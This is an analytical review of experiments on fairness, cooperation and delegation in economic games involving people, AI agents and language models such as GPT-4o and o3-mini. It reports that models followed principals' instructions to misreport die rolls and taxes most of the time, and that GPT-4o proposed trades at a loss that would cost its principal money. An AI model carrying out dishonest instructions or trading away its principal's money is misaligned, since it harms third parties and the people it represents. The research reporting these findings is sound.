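| Group | Share of best possible surplus | Chips offered per chip requested | Proposer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
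| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

People and GPT-4o created about the same surplus, but GPT-4o made much more generous offers. This generosity doesn't show in the group total because whatever one GPT-4o player gives away, another receives. An agent that made the same offers to people would give away its principal's money. GPT-4o also often traded too early and then lacked the chips for a better offer. In an example from the paper, a player gains $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones, and so can't accept an offer of ten for ten on the next turn, which would have brought $2.00.

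Generous offers don't prove that a model cares about others. Qian and colleagues told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss, but both sometimes proposed one anyway. The cause could be poor arithmetic or a habit of agreeableness from training, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, didn't concede in this way. They mostly offered one chip for one chip and gained almost nothing.

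People also tended to trade one chip for one chip, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a fairness norm. But trading equal numbers of chips doesn't bring equal gains when the players value the chips differently, and one-for-one is the easiest rule to apply. When players described their strategies afterwards, they mentioned maximising profit in 112 answers and collaboration in only 56.

The Bayesian agents' accepted trades were close to one for one, so much of their advantage must have come from making larger trades or choosing the right colours rather than from greedy offers. Their partners were other Bayesian agents, which were unusually easy to trade with because, unlike many people, they accept any offer that leaves them better off. Qian and colleagues never put people and machines in the same group, so their experiment can't show what a Bayesian agent would earn from trading with people.

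### When people exploit a cooperative machine

In a negotiation, an agent can refuse a bad deal. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied what people do when a machine has cooperated, or probably will, and can't withdraw its cooperation. They ran nine experiments with American participants, who each played one game once, against either a person or an AI. In the first four experiments, they told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

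In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and nothing for the first player. After being trusted, 75% of second players chose the equal outcome when their partner was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Distrust can't explain this gap, because these players already knew their partner had cooperated.

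In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared these players with the 604 Americans who had played them earlier. The table shows how often people cooperated in each study.

| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
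| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity, last choice | 43% | 22% | – | – |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In both games, Americans expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they cooperated less with the AI than with a person. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by deserting a cooperative partner, the difference in cooperation was small and not significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people took advantage of the AI when they could gain from it, rather than trying to beat it.

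The exploitation of AI partners is clearer in the Reciprocity game, where the partner takes a risk for the player's benefit with nothing extra to gain. The player then chooses between an equal split and taking everything. Americans split equally about half as often with an AI as with a person, and those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

The evidence is strongest for the Trust game, where the gap was large and reappeared in follow-up experiments with different descriptions of the AI. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less certain. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. In the follow-up experiments, exploitation was also weaker in Chicken.

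The Japanese results suggest that exploiting machines isn't universal. In the Trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller than in the United States. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. But the paper's claim that exploitation is "absent in Japan" is too strong. Cooperation in the Trust game was 10 percentage points lower with AI partners, and although this difference was not significant, a substantial effect remains possible. The Japanese participants also played later than the Americans, so the comparison can't separate the effect of country from the effect of date.

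Other experiments found no clear gap. In Ruvinsky and Huhns (2009), *Human Behavior in Mixed Human-Agent Societies*, people gave about as much to a software agent as to a person, and rewarded generosity from either about equally. However, the extended abstract gives no sample size, and a small experiment could easily miss a difference. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, described in the previous section, also found no clear gap.

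The Americans who took 100 points from a machine could be defended on the grounds that they hurt nobody. In some of the follow-up experiments, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But an agent that acts for someone usually represents an individual, who would personally end up with less money in a way that an institution does not.

### When the machine acts for another person

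In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 British participants played five games in which a January 2023 version of ChatGPT could decide for one player, who kept the resulting payoff. Nearly 2,000 of them made two choices in each situation, one in case the other player decided and one in case ChatGPT did. The two choices show how the same person treated a human and a machine.

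| Decision | Other player decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trusts the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |

Responders were stricter with offers from ChatGPT, but only by 0.05 units, or half a percent of the sum at stake. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.027) but too small to matter to most designers. The minimum offer people would accept matters more. It averaged above 4 out of 10, so many of these people would refuse an offer of 3 whoever made it. In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, by contrast, almost everyone would have accepted a similar offer. A designer would therefore need to test offers on the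 people the agent will meet.

The drop in generosity towards ChatGPT was larger, though still modest. People offered it 0.28 units less and were 7 percentage points less likely to cooperate with it in the prisoner's dilemma. That cooperation gap is about half the American gap in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. It may have been smaller partly because ChatGPT was acting for a person, but the two studies also differed in country, design and type of AI. Letting players tailor ChatGPT's decisions to their own preferences did not improve how others treated it.

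The explanations also differ. The American participants expected an AI to cooperate as often as a person and exploited it anyway, whereas the British participants rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. The British participants were wrong about the prisoner's dilemma, in which ChatGPT always cooperated.

ChatGPT's unconditional cooperation lowered the expected payoffs of the people it represented. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 3, while a lone defector gets 8 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Since 49% of people cooperated with ChatGPT, the person it represented could expect 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1, or about 3.0. A player who made the decision personally and cooperated as often as the average participant could expect about 4.4. Total payoffs rose with ChatGPT, but the gains went to the person facing it,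 who could expect about 6.5.

### Fairness with and without the power to refuse

Some of these results suggest that fairness prevents damaging refusals, and others that kindness invites exploitation. Both can be true because the experiments gave the agents different powers. In the negotiations over books, hats and balls, nobody scored unless the agent agreed to the deal. The fair agents' kindness was also conditional, since their envy weight of 0.75 gives a deal negative utility if the agent gets less than about 43% of what its partner gets. In the Trust game, by contrast, the AI had already let the other player decide the outcome.

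Exploitation is a problem mainly for agents that keep cooperating whatever happens. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, senior author of the American study, warns that people will use a robot for their own ends if they realise that it will be "cooperative no matter what". For example, she says, self-driving cars waiting to join a road will cause traffic jams if no driver ever lets them in.

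The natural remedy is conditional cooperation, which worked well for considerate agents that reciprocated in the simulated prisoner's dilemmas. There is less evidence on how it works with people. Karpus and colleagues used an AI that cooperated at a fixed rate, and Dvorak and colleagues collected ChatGPT's decisions before the games began, so neither team tested an agent that responds to how people treat it over time.

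Earlier research on repeated games gives some support to conditional cooperation. Karpus and colleagues cite 2018 work by Crandall and colleagues in which algorithms learned to draw people into cooperation, but only while people believed they were playing with another person. In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine. However, Whiting and colleagues reported in 2021 that people cooperated more efficiently with an openly artificial, talking robot than among themselves, although they cooperated with it less than with other people. Conditional cooperation may well limit an agent's losses, but these studies give little reason to expect that it will persuade people to treat a known machine as they would a person.

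When participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people. Hiding the machine might therefore help with this problem, but it conflicts with disclosure rules, including those in the European Union's AI Act. Karpus and colleagues add that it could backfire, because people who suspect that any partner might be a machine could start to exploit other people too.

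### What a single meeting cannot show

Most of these games lasted minutes, involved strangers and had small stakes. In the American Trust game, a point was worth two cents, so a player gained 60 cents by exploiting the AI. People might be greedier when more money is at stake, or more careful if the AI's owner could complain, sue or refuse to deal with them again. A one-off game also gives an agent no chance to build a reputation, which might account for much of the value of fairness. Chawla and colleagues point out that people's ratings of an agent matter more when they will negotiate with it again, but nobody in their experiment did.

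Experience with agents could make people more or less cooperative. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings might correct false beliefs about AI. Someone who discovers that ChatGPT always cooperates might start to trust it, or might defect every time. Qian and colleagues expect that people could bargain harder once they realise that language models concede, and that frequent dealings with agents that extract as much as they can could weaken people's own fairness norms. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines may also become less cooperative if they learn from people who exploit them.

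## Experiments in which people instruct agents to act for them

Several experiments suggest that people choose differently through an agent than in person. Bargaining through an agent made people fairer in some experiments and greedier in others, and people who could set a machine's goal often let it cheat. These results call into question one argument for fair agents, that an agent should choose as the person it acts for would, because it assumes that people would make the same choice either way.

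### Fairer offers, but not to other people's agents

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, recruited 194 Americans online to act as proposers. Each divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery, once in an ultimatum game and once in an impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. Some participants made their offers directly, while others entered their offers into an agent that made them on their behalf. Some believed they were facing a person, and others believed they were facing an agent that decided for a person. Every responder was actually a script.

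Participants offered 7.09 tickets on average through an agent and 6.33 directly. They offered 7.13 tickets to people and 6.29 to agents that represented people. Each gap is about 4% of the tickets, and both are statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.042 and p = 0.027). If the two effects add up, they roughly cancel when both sides use agents. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a market of agents to be fairer than a market of people.

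The lower offers to other people's agents fit the evidence in the previous section that people treat machines less generously. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) narrowed this gap by giving machines a familiar ethnicity or cooperative emotional expressions. The higher offers through people's own agents are harder to explain. Fear of refusal clearly affects offers, which averaged 8.27 tickets in the ultimatum game and 5.15 in the impunity game. But the effect of using an agent did not differ significantly between the two games, so this fear is probably not why people using agents offered more.

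De Melo and colleagues suggest that people see an agent as a lasting representative of their values and think about their reputation when they instruct it. Their own experiment gave people little reason to think about reputation, because participants were anonymous and each agent made one offer per game.

Participants' general attitudes mattered more to the size of their offers than whether they used an agent. A questionnaire on social value orientation classed 60% of them as cooperators, who offered 8.01 tickets on average, while the others offered 5.41. That gap is more than three times the gap between direct and delegated offers.

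### Refusing more often through a representative

In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2017), the same researchers asked 145 people to act as responders. Every proposer was again a script, which always offered 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. One group saw the offer and answered it. A second group programmed an agent by marking whether to accept or refuse each possible offer. A third group gave the same kind of instructions to another participant, who would represent them.

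Across the two games, people who answered directly accepted 53% of the offers, compared with 37% for those who used an agent and 38% for those who used a human representative. The lower acceptance rate therefore didn't depend on the representative being a machine.

De Melo and colleagues describe the extra refusals as increased fairness, but refusing doesn't always make the result fairer. If a responder refuses 2 tickets in the ultimatum game, both players get nothing. In the impunity game, the proposer still keeps 18, so the gap grows from 16 tickets to 18. Even so, about 35% of responders refused in the impunity game.

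An agent that follows the Fehr–Schmidt formula would never refuse in the impunity game. Accepting 2 tickets is worth 2 − 16α to the agent and refusing is worth −18α, so accepting is better however large the envy weight α is. People who refuse may want to show that they disapprove of the offer, a motive that a formula based only on final payoffs leaves out.

The refusals also reduce the principal's earnings. Using an agent lowered acceptance by 16 percentage points, so the average participant lost about 0.4 tickets per game when offers were 2 or 3 tickets. A stricter agent can recover this loss only if proposers know that it is strict and raise their offers, as in the theory of visible preferences. The proposers in this experiment were scripted, so they couldn't raise their offers in response.

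### Does deciding in advance make people fairer?

People have to instruct an agent before the other side has moved. Economists often have people decide this way without an agent, by asking them what they would do in every situation that might arise, which is called the strategy method. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which found that the method raised ultimatum offers and made responders more likely to refuse unfair ones. They also cite Brandts and Charness, who found no difference between the strategy method and direct play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

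In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch added the strategy method to their experiments. Participants who stated their decisions in advance, without an agent, also accepted fewer unfair offers than those who answered directly. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of agents comes from deciding in advance.

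The experiment doesn't show why timing matters. De Melo and colleagues argue that programming an agent forces people to find a rule that holds across every case, which leads them to think about norms and the other side's position. A simpler explanation is that someone who has just received an offer of 3 tickets may find it tempting, while someone filling in a table has nothing to give up yet. Another is that the table puts an offer of 3 next to an offer of 10, which makes the low offer look worse.

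This argument also cannot easily explain the higher offers in the 2016 experiment. Proposers made a single offer whether they programmed an agent or played directly, so neither group had to plan for a range of cases.

The researchers also tried a longer negotiation over several issues, in which the other side consistently made unfair offers. Participants programmed their agents by giving example replies to sets of offers, some fair and some unfair. They were less likely to reach an agreement through an agent than in person. Holding out may be a reasonable reply to an unfair opponent, but it leaves the principal without a deal. An agent that treated ordinary hard bargaining as unfair would lose worthwhile deals.

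Participants in the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and by Santos and colleagues stated in advance the lowest offers they would accept, instead of answering actual offers. If people are stricter in advance, the earlier figures from these experiments may overstate how often people would refuse in person, but may still be a good guide to what they would tell an agent to do.

### Delegating a contribution to a common target

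*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied a game in which a group tries to avoid a shared loss. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

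If everyone contributes 2 units per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference by giving 24 each. If the group falls short, that player keeps 4 on average.

In one version, participants picked one of five agents to play for them. Three always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4). A "compensator" contributed when the other players had given no more than 10 units in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent contributed when they had given at least 10. Participants saw only letters, not these names. In another version, participants programmed an agent by choosing its first contribution, a threshold, and what it should give when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent once play began.

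| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programmed agents | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that delegation increases cooperation and group success, but the study had too few groups to establish this. If two more of the twelve human groups had reached the target, their success rate would have been 83%. Even with the two kinds of delegation combined, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play directly or through agents.

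About 31% of the agents that people programmed always contributed 2 units, and about 41% compensated by giving more when the others gave less. Only about 10% reciprocated, and 8% never contributed. Reciprocal agents did well in the simulated prisoner's dilemmas, where withholding cooperation limits an agent's losses. Here, withholding a contribution from a group that has fallen behind could cost everyone their savings, so compensating makes more sense.

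Contributing also makes sense for a self-interested player. Someone whose contributions decide whether the group succeeds does better by giving 20 units and keeping the other 20 than by giving nothing, which would leave an expected 4. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that most participants in the version of the experiment with ready-made agents said they wanted to maximise the chance of group success. That aim also served their own interests, so the experiment can't separate self-interest from concern for others.

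Delegation could help even if it doesn't change anyone's preferences. Because the agents' rules were fixed, participants couldn't give up halfway through or react angrily when others contributed too little. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this a commitment device. They cite a study by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani in which delegating to other people also increased contributions to a public good with a threshold. They also describe a 2019 study by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch in which people who programmed machines cooperated more in a social dilemma, apparently because they thought more about long-term consequences.

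Payoffs varied more between participants when agents played, so the burden may have been shared less equally. Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play in person next time, although those who had programmed their own agent were more willing to delegate again.

### Agents that bargained harder than their owners

Older research on trading games suggests the opposite. De Melo and colleagues report that Grosz and colleagues found in 2004 that people programmed agents to be more demanding in negotiation than they were in person. They add that Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that programming an agent improved people's problem-solving and led them to make decisions that benefited them more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues group these studies with one by Manistersky and colleagues. They conclude that, in negotiation and trading, people design agents that are closer to the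 selfish players of game theory than people are when they deal with each other directly.

The study by Elmalech and colleagues suggests how thinking ahead could make some agents fairer and others greedier. In an ultimatum game, a person who looks for a general rule soon settles on an equal split. In a trading game, a person who does the same may find a more profitable strategy. Deciding in advance would then make people more consistent, but whether it made them fairer would depend on the game.

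People can also use delegates to avoid responsibility. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose another person to play a dictator game for them tended to choose whoever would give least. As a result, recipients got less than when people decided for themselves. In a similar experiment by Gawn and Innes, merely having the option to delegate reduced generosity. But Bartling and Fischbacher found that when others could punish unfairness, fair outcomes were about as common with delegation as without it.

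### Letting a machine cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the form of an instruction affects how much dishonesty people ask for. Their 597 American participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 every time would earn 60 cents while an honest report would earn 35. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the task to a simple program in one of three ways:

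- by rule, stating which number to report for each possible roll
- by example, choosing one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from
- by goal, setting a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. Of those who delegated, about 75% asked for honest reports when they wrote rules, 50% when they chose examples, and only 15% when they set a goal. A second experiment with 801 people had almost the same results. One group again had to report for themselves, while the others could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

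Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of ordering a lie. Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 1 as a 6. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and need not admit to having ordered a lie.

However, the 15% figure may exaggerate the effect of goals. Only one of the dial's seven settings, "maximize accuracy," counted as honest, and the other six counted as at least partly dishonest. People who set the dial at random would therefore have an honesty rate of 14%, almost exactly what the experiment found. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting because it looked like a reasonable compromise. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues also compared the totals that people asked their programs to report.

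In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. Participants classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the figure for rules, while independent raters classified 40% that way. Participants didn't clearly ask for more cheating when writing to a machine than when writing to a person.

Language models followed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to four language models from 2023 and 2024. When told to cheat fully, human agents often reported honestly, even though they earned less by disobeying. Without added safeguards, Llama 3.3 followed 79% of these instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder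 about honesty and fairness was not enough for most of the models.

In the die-roll experiment, only the researchers who paid the bonuses stood to lose money from a lie. Köbis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a task in which participants declared their earnings and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people told machine agents to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. The machines again carried out more of the fully dishonest instructions than people did. A human agent can refuse a dishonest instruction on grounds of conscience, and replacing that person with an obedient program removes this check.

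### What written instructions carry

Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, which allows far more variation than a table or dial. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), asked people to write instructions for language-model agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 for them to share. If the agents did not agree, neither side gained anything.

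Every participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer and another for a seller. They could test both in simulated negotiations as often as they wanted. Their agents then negotiated with other participants' agents, and each participant earned a bonus equal to their two agents' average gain divided by 1,000. A participant whose agents split every deal equally would earn $2. For comparison, other people negotiated over the same car in person.

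Although everyone had the same task and incentive, agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated directly, and they varied systematically with who had written the instructions. The agents had no information about the characteristics of the people who instructed them, yet measured characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. The text of the instructions, which the researchers converted into numbers, explained 63%. According to Imas's slides, using better models made little difference.

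People's traits therefore affected the outcome through the instructions they wrote, but this doesn't mean that the agents represented their preferences. The bonus gave everyone a reason to want as much surplus as possible, so if one person's agent gained less than another's, the most likely reason is that the person wrote worse instructions. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to write good instructions "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality. Some participants may also have cared about fairness despite the bonus, and their concessions would count as poor performance in the experiment.

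The results also bear on whether agents preserve fairness norms. EllMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports second-hand that about 35% of the study's deals between people were equal splits, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. EllMo sells simulated buyers and benefits from showing that they behave differently depending on their instructions, so these figures need checking against the study itself. They would fit the older trading-game research, since people bargaining in person had the same incentive as those who wrote instructions. But a lower share of exact equal splits doesn't prove that agents were greedier. Two people may agree on $20,000 because it is a round number, while two agents might settle on $19,850, which is almost as equal.

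The same summary reports that women did worse than men when selling in person, but that women's selling agents did better than men's. If that is right, an agent can reverse its principal's usual results.

### Can the form of instruction explain the conflict?

The studies differ in what people had to specify, so it is tempting to explain their results by the form of instruction.

| Study | What people specified | Task | Compared with acting in person |
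|---|---|---|---|
| De Melo and colleagues, 2016 | One offer | Ultimatum and impunity games | Higher offers |
| De Melo and colleagues, 2017 | A reply to each offer | Ultimatum and impunity games | More refusals |
| De Melo and colleagues, 2018 | Example replies | Negotiation with an unfair opponent | Fewer agreements |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | A ready-made agent or a few settings | Collective-risk dilemma | Possibly more groups succeeded |
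| Köbis and colleagues | Rules, examples or a goal | Reporting die rolls | Less honesty, especially with a goal |
| Imas and colleagues | Free text | Selling a car | Results at least as varied |

Under this explanation, rules make people act fairly because people who write them have to spell out what the agent will do, while goals let people benefit from bad conduct without ordering it. The die-roll results partly support this, as honesty was highest with rules, lower with examples and lowest with goals.

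But it can't explain the whole conflict. Participants who wrote rules in the die-roll experiment filled in a table with one entry for each possible roll, much as responders in the 2017 ultimatum game did for each possible offer. Yet compared with people who acted directly, the ultimatum game responders were stricter about fairness, while the die-roll participants were laxer about honesty. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop in honesty.

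Delegation made refusing an unfair offer more common and reporting a low roll less common, though both cost the principal money, so money doesn't explain the difference either. A more plausible reason is that the ultimatum game involves another person who has apparently behaved badly, while the die-roll task involves no other player. People may be eager to have an agent punish someone else's misconduct and equally willing to have it cheat on their behalf.

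Köbis and colleagues compared forms of instruction directly, but they studied cheating, not sharing. De Melo and colleagues used rules in one game and examples in another, so any effect of the form can't be separated from the effect of the game. A better test would use one game, such as the ultimatum game, and randomly assign people to instruct an agent by rule, example, goal or free text. It would also need a group that decided in advance without an agent, to separate the effect of the form of instruction from the effect of deciding in advance.

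The results of such a test would depend on which goals principals could choose. A dial that runs from "maximise my payoff" to "split equally" makes fairness an explicit option, but one that runs from "cautious" to "ambitious" does not. If a designer offers only the second dial, principals can't ask for fairness, and the designer may conclude from the lack of such requests that they don't care about it.

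### Which of the principal's choices to copy

If people decide differently through an agent than when they play directly, a designer has to choose which decision the agent should reproduce. In the 2017 experiment, an agent trained to imitate people in direct play would accept about half of the unfair offers, though many of the people it represented would have told it to refuse. An agent that followed instructions would refuse more often, but the person it represented might later regret the lost tickets.

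Neither decision obviously reflects the principal's real preference. The one made in advance may be more considered, but the person making it doesn't yet feel what they lose by refusing. The 2016 and 2017 experiments compared different groups of people, so they show that average behaviour changed, but not that a particular person would give two different answers. Participants also weren't asked which answer they would stand by after seeing both.

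An explicit instruction should normally take priority over a prediction of what the principal would do in person, because the principal has at least authorised it. A vague goal is weaker evidence of what the principal has authorised. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" may not have thought about the lies this requires, or may prefer not to. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for principals to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. An interface could instead turn the goal into specific cases, such as "report a 1 as a 6", and ask the principal to approve them. By the researchers' reasoning, this should bring honesty closer to the level they found with rules, but it would also take more of the principal's time.

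A good agent also shouldn't copy everything about its principal, since someone who bargains badly or writes unclear instructions presumably doesn't want an agent that reproduces the weakness. The used-car experiment shows how easily this can happen when people write instructions as free text. A designer can reduce the problem by asking people questions, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* did when it interviewed volunteers about prices and negotiating style before setting up their agents. Asking what the principal considers a fair deal would help distinguish someone who wants to be generous from someone who forgot to ask for more.

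Some people may not want to delegate such decisions at all. In the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said, after trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, that they would rather do it themselves in future. The tasks were short, and people might feel differently about a week of negotiation. Designers can also offer less than full delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI advisers and coaches with delegates in negotiations between several parties. An adviser could point out that an offer of 3 tickets is below the limit its user set earlier, and leave the user to decide whether that limit still applies.

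## Language models: measuring their social preferences and training new ones

A language model has tendencies before anyone gives it instructions. Even a well-written instruction may not stop it from giving away too much or refusing offers that its principal would accept. Researchers measure these tendencies by having models play the games that economists use to study people. They have tried to change the tendencies with prompts, worked examples and rewards.

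### From choices to weights

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects had played: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. In each game, GPT-4o chose a move for every position it might be in and estimated how other players would choose. It played the whole set 50 times, with no memory of earlier games.

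To turn these choices into weights, they used van Leeuwen and Alger's formula, which combines inequity aversion with a Kantian preference:

U = (1 − κ) · expected payoff + κ · payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α · expected gap when behind − β · expected gap when ahead

Suppose a player moves second, after the other player has cooperated. In one of the dilemmas, cooperating earns each player 45, while defecting earns the second player 90 and leaves the other with 10. Leaving κ aside, cooperating is worth 45 to the second player and defecting is worth 90 − 80β, so the player cooperates only if the guilt weight β is above 0.56. In another dilemma, cooperating earns each player 75, while defecting earns the second player 80 and leaves the other with 20, so the threshold is only 0.08. Someone who defects in the first dilemma but cooperates in the second therefore has a guilt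 weight between 0.08 and 0.56, and the other games narrow the range. Refused offers reveal the envy weight α in a similar way.

The Kantian weight matters where imagining that everyone acts alike changes the answer. In the 45-point dilemma, if both players cooperate when moving first and defect in response to cooperation, they average 50 points over the two roles, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. A Kantian concern therefore counts against returning cooperation in this dilemma, but in favour of it in the other five.

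Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so the model of choice turns utilities into probabilities:

P(strategy) = e^(U/λ) / sum of e^(U/λ) over all strategies

The number λ measures the noise in a player's choices. If one option is worth 3.8 more than the only alternative, a player with GPT-4o's estimated noise of 1.77 takes it 90% of the time, compared with 63% for a player with the human estimate of 7.19. A computer then searches for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

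### Cooperative GPT-4o and selfish reasoning models

The table shows average choices over the six versions of each game, and the fitted weights where Lu and colleagues report them.

| | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with cooperation | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trusts the other player | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
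| Repays trust | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 2% | 1% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Guilt weight | 0.24 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Envy weight | 0.16 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Kantian weight | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | – |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people, even though it was instructed to do whatever it thought would maximise its points. People cooperated on their first move between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on the dilemma, and GPT-4o between 94% and 100%. The payoffs barely affected GPT-4o's choices, and raising the imaginary value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made little difference.

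The prompt may have contributed to this pattern. It included two sample answers to show the format, and the first represented cooperating, returning cooperation and defecting after a defection. GPT-4o gave that combination in nearly every dilemma. It can't have copied the whole sample, because its estimates of what others would do were different from those in the sample. A test with other sample answers would show how much of the cooperation came from the prompt.

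The small 2025 reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini played almost exactly as a self-interested player would. Against people, they would do well when proposing a split, since most people accept unequal ones in this game, but badly when they have to trust someone. In one trust game, a player who doesn't trust gets 30 points, while a player who does gets 70 if the partner repays the trust and 20 otherwise. In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, 51% of partners repaid it, so trusting was worth about 45 points on average. o3-mini expected only 3% to repay it and never trusted anyone. A selfish agent with such pessimistic beliefs earns its principal less money than one that trusts.

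### Which findings hold for other models

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, divide amounts of 2 to 10 units in an ultimatum game. They estimate an envy weight of 0.45 and a guilt weight of 0.54. Like GPT-4o, Gemma appears to avoid being ahead more strongly than being behind. Corazzini and colleagues call this the reverse of the human pattern, but van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects also showed more guilt than envy on average.

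The envy estimate fits poorly with Gemma's behavior. An agent with an envy weight of 0.45 refuses anything below about 24% of the total, so it would turn down 1 or 2 units out of 10. Gemma accepted any positive offer. The smallest was 1 unit out of 10, and accepting it is compatible with any envy weight from 0 to 0.125. The guilt estimate comes from Gemma's average offers, but a proposer can also offer nearly half because it expects low offers to be rejected.

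o3-mini looks very different in a test of punishment. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, put four models and about 1,000 people in the position of an observer with 10 points, who watches one player divide 30 points with another. The observer can pay a price of between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. A self-interested observer never pays. o3-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than people did.

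People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing took more of their points. The models mostly didn't punish a 15–15 split, but they punished a 16–14 split at a high rate and more unequal splits at about the same rate. Inequity aversion doesn't easily explain the jump between 15–15 and 16–14. The observer is behind the other two by a combined 10 points in both cases, and moving one point from the recipient to the divider raises the value of punishing by only half the envy weight. The models seem to have followed something closer to a rule of punishing any inequality.

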